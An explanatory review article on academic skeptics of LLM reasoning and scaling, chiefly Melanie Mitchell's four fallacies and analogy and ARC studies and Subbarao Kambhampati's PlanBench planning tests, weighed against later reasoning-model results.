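# Academic skeptics of LLM scaling: Melanie Mitchell, Subbarao Kambhampati and others

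## What the skeptics claim, and Mitchell's four fallacies

Since 2021 a group of academic researchers has argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are matching patterns when they seem to reason. Many of them also doubt that making the models larger will by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that does most tasks at least as well as humans. Two of the most persistent are Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University. Both worked in older areas of AI before studying language models. Mitchell's 1990 doctorate was on a program that solved analogies between strings of letters, and she has worked on abstraction and analogy ever since. Kambhampati's field is automated planning, where programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting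 state to a goal, often with a guarantee that the plan will work.

### Language models and scaling

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The network takes in some text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chatbot writes all its text by repeating this loop. Engineers call the first and largest stage of training pretraining. They measure it by the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A lower loss means the model gave the real text a higher probability.

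Scaling means improving models by increasing their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), their training data and their computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by a team that included Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, gave a simple relation for pretraining. When neither data nor computation is the bottleneck, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N as a power law:

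L(N) ≈ (N_c / N)^α, with α about 0.076

Here N_c is a constant that the team fitted to its measurements. Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the remaining loss by about 16%, so progress is predictable but requires ever larger models. The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, and much of the dispute is about those abilities.

Optimists fill the gap by extrapolation. They argue that predicting the last line of a proof takes more than grammar, so a model with a low enough loss should have learned much of whatever produced the text. Larger models could also summarise, explain jokes and write code without separate training for each. Amodei has said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", a forecast that Fortune (2025) reported alongside academics' doubts.

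Since late 2024 developers have also scaled the training that follows pretraining and the computation a model uses while answering. They can increase either without changing pretraining. A reasoning model is an LLM that they train further, mostly by rewarding answers that a checker finds correct, so that it writes a long text before it answers. Most people call that text a chain of thought or reasoning trace; a more neutral name is intermediate tokens. Arguments against scaling from 2021 or 2023 were mostly about pretraining, so they don't automatically apply to these newer kinds of scaling.

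### Three claims that come apart

Someone who says that LLMs can't reason may be making a claim about performance, mechanism or scaling. The performance claim is that models fail at a stated kind of task. The mechanism claim is that when models succeed, they do so by matching patterns, not by reasoning. The scaling claim is that more scaling will not remove the failures or lead to general intelligence. A model could fail at a task this year and pass after its next round of training, which would refute the performance claim but not the mechanism claim. Researchers have tested these claims with tasks that involve analogies, planning and long procedures.

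Kambhampati makes the first two claims. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he reports that GPT-4 could not reliably produce working plans, and he finds no compelling reason to think LLMs reason or plan in the normal sense of those words. Mitchell's early position is milder than her reputation might suggest. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she holds that deep-learning systems don't understand their data in the human sense, but she treats it as an open debate whether more layers and more data could fix this "or whether something more fundamental is missing". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, stated the scaling claim plainly in early 2025, when he said that nobody would reach human-level AI merely by making LLMs bigger, as Fortune reported.

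Other researchers shared LeCun's doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a panel on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches, a category broader than LLMs, would produce AGI. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on (about 55% chose reasoning and 31% embodied AI), so the 76% probably describes fewer than 475 people. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The survey is decent evidence of what academics believed at that point, but it tells us little about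 what scaling can do.

Later surveys asked different questions, so none directly updates the 76% figure. In one that Tech Brew (2025) covered, 51% of researchers said AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That is compatible with the AAAI result, since a researcher can expect AGI and still think it needs new ideas. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests they may not think the technology has stalled, although worries about present harms could also explain it. The same month, Stanford's long-running AI100 study concluded that scaling is hitting limits (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Expert opinion remains split.

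### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati calls LLMs "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the nth word from the n−1 words before it, and the early ones did this by counting how often each sequence occurred. He puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at roughly a 3001-gram model. He uses "approximate retrieval" to mean that an LLM rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt, word by word, from patterns in its training data, whereas a database indexes its records and returns them exactly. On this view, an LLM isn't guaranteed to reproduce even a text it was trained on. It will also mix and match, and users call this creativity when they like the result and hallucination when they don't.

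The n-gram comparison proves less than it seems to. Almost every long prompt is new, so nobody could fill in a table of 3,001-word sequences by counting. The network has to generalise from contexts in its training data to new ones, and the label "n-gram" doesn't specify how. The function that turns 3,000 tokens into the next one could contain a search procedure and still fit the definition.

So Kambhampati needs further evidence, and he explains well why correct answers won't supply it. His example is the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. It may have revealed something about the first candidate who faced it, but now it mostly shows who has studied the question banks, and an LLM has, in effect, studied all of them. His remedy is obfuscation, which means replacing the meaningful names in a problem with misleading or random ones, keeping the logic the same, and checking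 whether the model still does as well. This makes his theory falsifiable. Without some test of this kind, no score could count against it, because he also says that extra training on planning problems merely converts planning into retrieval, so any improvement could be explained as better retrieval.

The dispute also depends on what counts as reasoning. Kambhampati wants "principled" reasoning, which requires being able to establish from first principles that an answer is correct. He grants that spotting patterns is useful and that good mathematicians do it, but he counts a hunch as reasoning only when whoever has it can check it. Among his colleagues who answered the reasoning questions in the AAAI survey, only 37.4% required guaranteed correctness before they would call a process reasoning, and 44.7% agreed that reasoning involves search. According to the panel's chapter on reasoning, which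 Kambhampati co-chaired, reasoning with guarantees is hard for humans as well. A person can therefore accept everything he says about guarantees and still think that LLMs reason fallibly, as people mostly do.

### The four fallacies

In 2021, Mitchell tried to explain why experts keep making overoptimistic forecasts about AI. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, declared that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Carmakers later promised self-driving cars by 2020. Periods of optimism and heavy funding have repeatedly ended in disappointment and an "AI winter". Mitchell's explanation is partly technical. Networks learn shortcuts, which are surface regularities that give the right answer on a test without the concept the test is meant to measure, so they look more capable than they are and fail when conditions change. She attributes the rest of the problem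 to four fallacies in how people think about intelligence.

The first fallacy is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 each as a first step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart likened it to counting a monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards the moon. The comparison suits Deep Blue, which only played chess, much better than it suits current LLMs, because a single network can now write code, translate and answer medical questions. This breadth doesn't prove generality, but it is roughly what one would expect if there were a continuum, and Mitchell offers no way to distinguish progress that leads to general intelligence from progress that will stop short of it.

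The second fallacy Mitchell identifies is the assumption that easy things are easy and hard things are hard. People see, walk and chat without effort, so they underestimate how complex these activities are. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to get computers to play checkers at an adult level than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Mitchell complains that researchers keep forgetting this. When DeepMind described Go as one of the most challenging domains, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is far harder for a machine.

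This one can be checked against recent data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants, each family built from a seed question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a system that is right 97% of the time on independent tries gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. People would slip too, and the exam counts a task as "easy" if a majority of humans can do it, which doesn't mean they would get it right every time.

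The questions began as known failures, so the scores probably understate how well the best models handle easy tasks in general. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation, seeing and walking among the hardest challenges for machines. Conversation no longer belongs on that list, but seeing still does to a degree. Visual perception produced 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models write more intermediate tokens helped much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues contrast these errors with the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude and released in November 2026. The contrast is broadly consistent with Moravec's paradox. Mitchell's ordering of easy and hard has partly survived, though the gap at the easy end has shrunk to a few percent on a single try. The exam has no tasks for robots, so it doesn't test skills like walking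 down a crowded pavement.

The third fallacy is the "wishful mnemonic", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for the habit of calling part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understands. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. Mitchell finds the habit widespread. Her examples include IBM's boast that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts and benchmarks with "reading comprehension" in the title. When machines beat the human scores on several such benchmarks, journalists reported that computers read better than people, but part of the explanation was that the tests rewarded shortcuts. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a talk of hers, explains that once we say a program reads, we drift into supposing that it does something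 close to human reading.

This fallacy is the most durable of the four, and "reasoning model" is an obvious new candidate for the list. But renaming a routine G0034 doesn't settle whether it understands anything, and a deflating name can beg the question just as an inflating one can. "Approximate retrieval" sounds like something that couldn't possibly be thinking, but the skeptic still has to test that by experiment.

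Mitchell's fourth fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought that neural networks had a few orders of magnitude fewer connections than the brain and trusted "the hardware people" to fix that. She responds with research on embodied cognition, the view that human concepts depend on perception, action and emotion. She makes the same objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human goals.

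This seems the weakest of the four arguments. The evidence is about how human intelligence is built, and it doesn't follow that every intelligence must be built that way. Systems without bodies have since done mathematics that no person had managed to do. A defender could reply that common sense is different from mathematics, and the AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI does say that text leaves out mundane knowledge that people take for granted. But the chapter also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning how causes work. Mitchell is fair to say, cautiously, that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated, but it is also unclear whether they are inseparable.

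### Meaning, card catalogs and Jabberwocky

People often group two other academic arguments with these. The linguist Emily Bender, writing with Alexander Koller in 2020, argued that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. Text supplies only the words, so they concluded that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. If the argument is sound, it sets a limit in principle on what scaling text can achieve, and it doesn't depend on models failing a benchmark. It applies less clearly to models that also train on images or earn rewards for correct answers. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that the term "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. She also objects to people promoting benchmarks as measures of "natural language understanding", which is close to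 Mitchell's third point.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are a cultural and social technology, which lets people use information that others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to treat them primarily as intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains that pretraining fits a probability distribution to a mass of text, a prompt conditions that distribution, and the output is a sample from it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote thousands of earlier applications. Unlike Bender, these four accept that meaning gets through, and they attribute it to the people who wrote the text. In his own commentary, Shalizi adds, more bluntly than the joint paper, that LLMs aren't reasoning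 or planning systems at all. His description of pretraining is accurate but doesn't establish this, for the same reason that Kambhampati's "n-gram model" didn't: it describes what the model fits, but not what the model computes in order to fit it.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue the other side in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. They point out that a card catalog can't diagnose patients or do your homework. More importantly, they deny that pattern matching is an alternative to intelligence and call it "a key ingredient". As evidence, they replaced most of the content words in a passage with random invented ones, in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as -ing, then asked an LLM to translate the passage. It translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair".

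To rule out memorization, the researchers used texts too new to be in any training data. One was a sports story from that same day, and its nonsense version kept the numbers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recovered that the story was about American football, that a player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards, and that a team was offering him one more year for $12 million. But it got both teams wrong and described seven mediocre years as "steady growth". In a second test, on a Reddit post, OpenAI's o3 recovered the gist (someone wondering whether a food from a grocery store was safe to eat) but got many specifics wrong. When the researchers restored one real word, "Netherlands", the translation was nearly right, except that it replaced pork with beef.

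Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas offer these examples as illustrations ahead of a fuller study, and the errors are what one would expect from a system that reconstructs a likely text rather than the actual one. Kambhampati could take the football story as a good example of approximate retrieval. But the examples make it harder to say that the model is "merely matching patterns", because matching that works on grammatical structure alone, without the familiar vocabulary, is very different from looking things up. Replacing the vocabulary also resembles the obfuscation that Kambhampati uses to expose retrieval, yet here the model copes. The difference may be that a disguised football story can still be matched to thousands of other football stories. A puzzle with an unfamiliar rule, or a plan whose renamed actions correspond to nothing in particular, can't be matched in this way, so the model has to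 work with the structure itself.

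## Mitchell's tests of analogy and abstraction

If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because they notice that the last letter moved one step along the alphabet and do the same to the new string. The rule "change the last letter to d" also fits the example and gives ijd, but that seems a poor analogy. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter strings as a miniature world for studying how people make analogies. In the 1980s he and Mitchell wrote Copycat, a program to solve these puzzles, as her doctoral project. The puzzles require flexibility but almost no knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet. For example, a good solver given iijjkk treats each pair as a single letter and answers iijjll.

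Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 UCLA undergraduates. Without training on the task, GPT-3 did better than the average student. It also tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies across problem types. To guard against memorization, the researchers invented a second test, digit matrices, which are 3×3 grids of numbers with one cell missing that follow the rules of Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test. GPT-3 also beat the average of 40 students on this test, although the best student got everything right. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained to.

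### Reordered alphabets

Unlike the digit matrices, which were new, letter-string problems use the familiar alphabet. Runs like "a b c d e" are common in training text, so a model might do well on these problems by continuing familiar sequences. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by first giving the solver a fictional alphabet. One of their sample prompts swaps only b and u, so the alphabet starts "a u c d e" and later runs "s t b v w".

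The example is then a u c d → a u c e. Only the last letter changed, from d to e, which comes right after d in this alphabet. So the rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it. If the new string is q r s t, the answer is q r s b, because b follows t here. A solver that used the normal alphabet out of habit would write q r s u.

Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven alphabets for each number, and also built alphabets out of symbols such as % and &. They recruited 263 people online and gave each of them 14 problems. On the simplest problems, averaged over ordinary and fictional alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well however strange the alphabet was, while the models got worse, especially with symbols. The difference between people and models shrank on harder problems.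 When a problem combined three complications, such as doubled letters and reversed order, people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 19.5%. Hodel and West had already found much the same in their *Response* (2023), which tested 121 undergraduates. The students did about as well on a reordered alphabet as on the ordinary one, while GPT-3 fell below 10% on several types of problem.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to Hodel and West, and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's paper, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They attributed LLMs' errors on reordered alphabets to difficulty with counting, since these problems require working out each letter's position in a list, which LLMs were known to do badly. So they let GPT-4 write and run code. In one problem, q a h v became q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same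 way. It wrote code to look up the positions and found that the last letter had moved two places, from position 15 to position 17. It then moved from f at position 6 to t at position 8 and correctly answered k w b t. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. It did equally well on a second alphabet that the researchers had just made up, so it wasn't remembering published problems.

This reply seriously weakens the inference from "fails on reordered alphabets" to "can't make analogies". If a model finds and explains the right rule but then loses its place in a list, the error lies in how it handles the list. GPT-4 also used code for this without being told to, and without any hint that positions mattered. But the two versions differed in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, whereas the version with code wrote out its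 working first. The working may have helped as much as the code did. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, because they had to mark its answers by hand.

Counting doesn't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In the original digit matrices, the empty cell is always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put it somewhere else, people's accuracy rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%, but GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 could still find the empty cell, locating it correctly in all nine checks. It also scored 79.2% on the matrices when they replaced the digits with strange symbols. One plausible explanation is that when the empty cell is at the end, the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what an LLM learns to predict.

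So both sides were partly right. The models could solve new analogies, but they were more fragile than people in ways unrelated to analogy. None of them was a reasoning model, so we can't learn much about current systems from the dispute.

### Puzzles grouped by concept

Mitchell's later work uses pictures. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic concepts that people have from early childhood, such as objects, small numbers, symmetry and containment.

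Solving one ARC puzzle doesn't show whether the solver has a general concept or a trick that happens to work. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) also worried that ARC might be too hard to be useful, so in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* they made an easier set of puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles, each with three test grids, for 480 grids in all. A solver that has the general concept of "inside" should solve all the variations on it.

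Early LLMs did much worse than people. People in the 2023 study got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt, while GPT-4o, a later member of the GPT-4 family, got 14.6% when the grids came as text and none when they came as images. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did substantially worse than the text-only one, and concluded that a large gap remained between people and the best AI. The large gap in scores lasted less than two years.

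### Asking for the rule

In late 2024 a preview of o3, a reasoning model, scored 88% on a set of ARC puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. Mitchell's group then tested whether three models had learned the concepts behind such puzzles or found shortcuts, in Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (first titled *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*). For each ConceptARC puzzle, a model had to give the finished grid and state in plain English the rule it had used.

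The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule expresses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. A shortcut fits all the examples without using that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was "remove the top and bottom objects", which Claude Sonnet 4 gave. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another group of puzzles, where shapes overlap in a stack, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box.

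The table shows the results, in percent, when models could also run code. The last column counts intended rules across all 480 grids, including those the model got wrong.

| Model and input | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Shortcut, among correct grids | Intended rule, among all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 57.5 |
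| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 23.5 |

With text input, o3 did slightly better than people. But it reached the correct grid by the intended rule only about 55% of the time, so its accuracy overstates how often it grasped the concept. When people got a grid right and gave a rule clear enough to classify, their rule was the intended one 91% of the time and a shortcut 4% of the time.

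With images, by contrast, accuracy understates how often the models grasped the intended rule. All three stated the rule more often than they produced the right grid, and Gemini stated it four times as often. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so accuracy here mostly measures visual perception. Psychologists distinguish between performance (what someone does on a test) and competence (the ability the test is supposed to measure). Webb and colleagues had defended GPT-4 on the same grounds when they attributed its errors to trouble with counting.

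Claude's accuracy on the text grids was 20 percentage points lower than o3's, but it stated the intended rule just as often. On this evidence, o3 wasn't far ahead at abstraction, even though a ranking by accuracy would put it there.

Shortcuts count against a model because they carry over less well, even though a rule that fits every example is a good hypothesis and the designers' preference has no special authority. The study's figures imply that o3, working from text, got the test grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated a shortcut.

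The comparison with people is less reliable. People saw colours, while the models read numbers that stood for colours, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red, and many of the shortcuts relied on the order of those numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have used the same shortcuts if they had worked from the numbers. When the researchers repeated 48 of the grids three times, only about 55% of the rules got the same label every time. A model also may not have used its stated rule to find its answer, although the rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases.

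### The ARC-AGI scores

ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, has two harder successors. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The third version replaces the fixed grids with interactive environments that the solver has to explore. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve all of the environments and that frontier models scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

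These scores refute the performance claim for this kind of puzzle. In 2023 Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell wrote that AI had not yet achieved the flexibility that ARC demands, but ARC scores no longer seem to support that statement. The scores also count against the scaling claim in its broad form, since the failures that were expected to persist disappeared within eighteen months. They don't vindicate pretraining in particular, because the scores alone can't separate its effects from those of later training and computation spent while answering. The 30-point difference between the two setups shows that the software around a model matters too.

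These scores neither strengthen nor weaken the claim about mechanism, because they count only correct outputs, and o3 had already produced some correct outputs without using the intended concepts. Beger and colleagues did run one small check on a later model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as ! and ?, which leaves every puzzle's logic unchanged. Accuracy dropped from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the usual number code. It may have, though the symbols may also just be harder to read. Either way, the model kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1.

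*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading models. The researchers wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts, each with ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so it doesn't seem to have consistently found the rule and then applied it. But if its errors had been random, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of the puzzles, so it does seem to have had a reliable rule for a fair number of them. It did well on "center" (83%) and badly on "count" (33%) and "same and different" (36%). The study compared models only with one another, so we don't know how consistent people would be.

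Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the model's internal state after it had read a puzzle's examples, and checked which puzzles produced similar states. In 73% of comparisons in the middle layers, two puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar states than two that didn't. Chance would give 50%. The figure was still almost 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model represents something more abstract than the appearance of the grids, which counts against the view that it matches only surface patterns. The researchers say the evidence is correlational, and they haven't shown that the model uses these representations to produce its answers.

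Another of their results supports Mitchell's suspicion of high scores. They trained a network with only 18 million parameters from scratch on 24 examples of each puzzle. It solved all ten test grids in 58% of the puzzles, far more than any of the LLMs. Enough practice on a particular kind of puzzle can evidently substitute for a lot of general ability.

### Clever Hans and the six principles

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study babies and animals, who also have to test minds that may not work like an adult human's. She argued this in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, and wrote it up in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

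Mitchell's main example is Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official study found his abilities genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled experiments and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was responding to tiny changes in the questioner's expression that showed him when to stop tapping.

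Mitchell draws six principles from cases like this. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines. They should doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and run control experiments to test other explanations. They should vary the test items, ask what mechanism produced the answers, and separate performance from competence. They should also study errors and publish negative results. She admires how psychologists argued for years over whether babies prefer helpful puppets. A 2007 experiment suggested they do, a 2012 experiment suggested they simply like seeing a puppet bounce, and a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

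This is good advice, and the exchange over letter strings shows how well it can work. But the comparison with Hans fits some of the results better than others. Hans could no longer answer arithmetic questions once Pfungst removed the cue, whereas GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after Mitchell's group removed the number code.

Mitchell has kept to this position in 2026. She published the six principles in *AI Magazine*, and Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and that AI works by non-human mechanisms. She also complains that people dismiss careful negative results because AI is improving so fast. She has a point, because expected improvements don't refute results from current models. But rapid improvement does limit how far those results generalize.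 The rule study tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its percentages may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Mitchell wants better tests, not harder ones. Her group's newest benchmark, Beger, Yi and Mitchell's *PotARCin* (2026), treats each ARC puzzle as a small skill and tests it in five ways. A model that really understands the rule should be able not only to produce the right grid but also, for instance, to define the rule as a program that runs. The benchmark includes 50 new puzzles that the group made by hand, so that a model can't rely on having seen the public ones.

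## Kambhampati's tests of planning

Mitchell's group had to sort models' rules by hand and argue over which ones counted as shortcuts. Tests of planning avoid this problem because a program can check whether a plan works.

### A planning problem, with and without its names

A classical planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. In the standard definition, which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, use for their tests, a state is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. An action a is available in state s only if all its preconditions are in s. If it adds the facts add(a) and deletes the facts del(a), the next state is

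s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is a sequence of available actions that ends in a state where the goal is true.

Blocksworld is a popular test domain with some blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. Suppose B is on C, A and C are on the table, and the goal is to have C on A. The hand can't pick up C straight away because B is in the way, and it shouldn't move B onto A, where C has to go. The shortest plan has four steps:

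| Step | Preconditions | The same step in Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack B from C | B is on C, B is clear, the hand is empty | Feast b from c |
| Put down B | The hand is holding B | Succumb b |
| Pick up C | C is on the table, C is clear, the hand is empty | Attack c |
| Stack C on A | The hand is holding C, A is clear | Overcome c from a |

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its terms replaced with unrelated words. "Clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "is on" becomes "craves". The problem now starts with harmony and b craving c, and the goal is for c to crave a. The prompt gives all the rules in these terms. For example, attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony, and produces pain.

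A planning program uses names only as labels, to match effects with preconditions, so a consistent renaming leaves its search exactly the same. Drew McDermott, who had warned about wishful mnemonics, introduced obfuscated domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the entrants didn't depend on knowledge of particular domains. If an LLM's score drops after the same change, the model must have relied partly on the names. Kambhampati's explanation is that the model does approximate retrieval, and its training data contains a lot about stacking blocks and nothing about feasting one object from another.

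One objection is that people would probably do worse on Mystery Blocksworld too, since familiar words help them keep track of the state, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. A drop in performance shows that the solver differs from a planning program, but not that it only retrieves. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each. Of these, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. But the study had no human baseline for Mystery Blocksworld.

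A person could, however, translate the problem back into blocks. Kambhampati's group later gave GPT-4 the full translation in the prompt and suggested using it. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the obfuscated problems, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. This is better evidence for Kambhampati than the original drop in performance, because GPT-4 no longer had to work out what the strange words meant.

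### From GPT-4 to o1

The main PlanBench test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which need between 2 and 16 steps. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 210 of them without a worked example. It solved only 1 when the problems were obfuscated with misleading words, and none when they were obfuscated with random strings. They also trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 separate problems with solutions, after which it solved 122 of the 600. Even when they ignored preconditions and let facts stay true after an action should have made them false, roughly 39% of GPT-4's plans didn't reach the goal.

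Newer models improved on the ordinary problems but not much on the obfuscated ones. By September 2024 the best standard LLM, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the obfuscated ones. Up to this point, the evidence fitted well with the idea that LLMs rely on approximate retrieval.

Then OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within about a week for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the obfuscated ones. It also solved 37.3% of a version with newly generated random strings, so it can't simply have memorized the published Mystery vocabulary. The three researchers had pressed the mechanism claim hardest, but they made a real concession on it, writing that earlier LLMs were roughly "approximate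 retrievers" while o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner".

But they also found that o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, even with the ordinary names. They gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, such as having C on D and D on C at once. It recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote out a full plan for the other 54. On the random-string version, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. A longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found that it solved 94% of problems about delivering packages and 52% of an obfuscated version. It solved only 12.7% of problems in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes where a wrong move can be irreversible.

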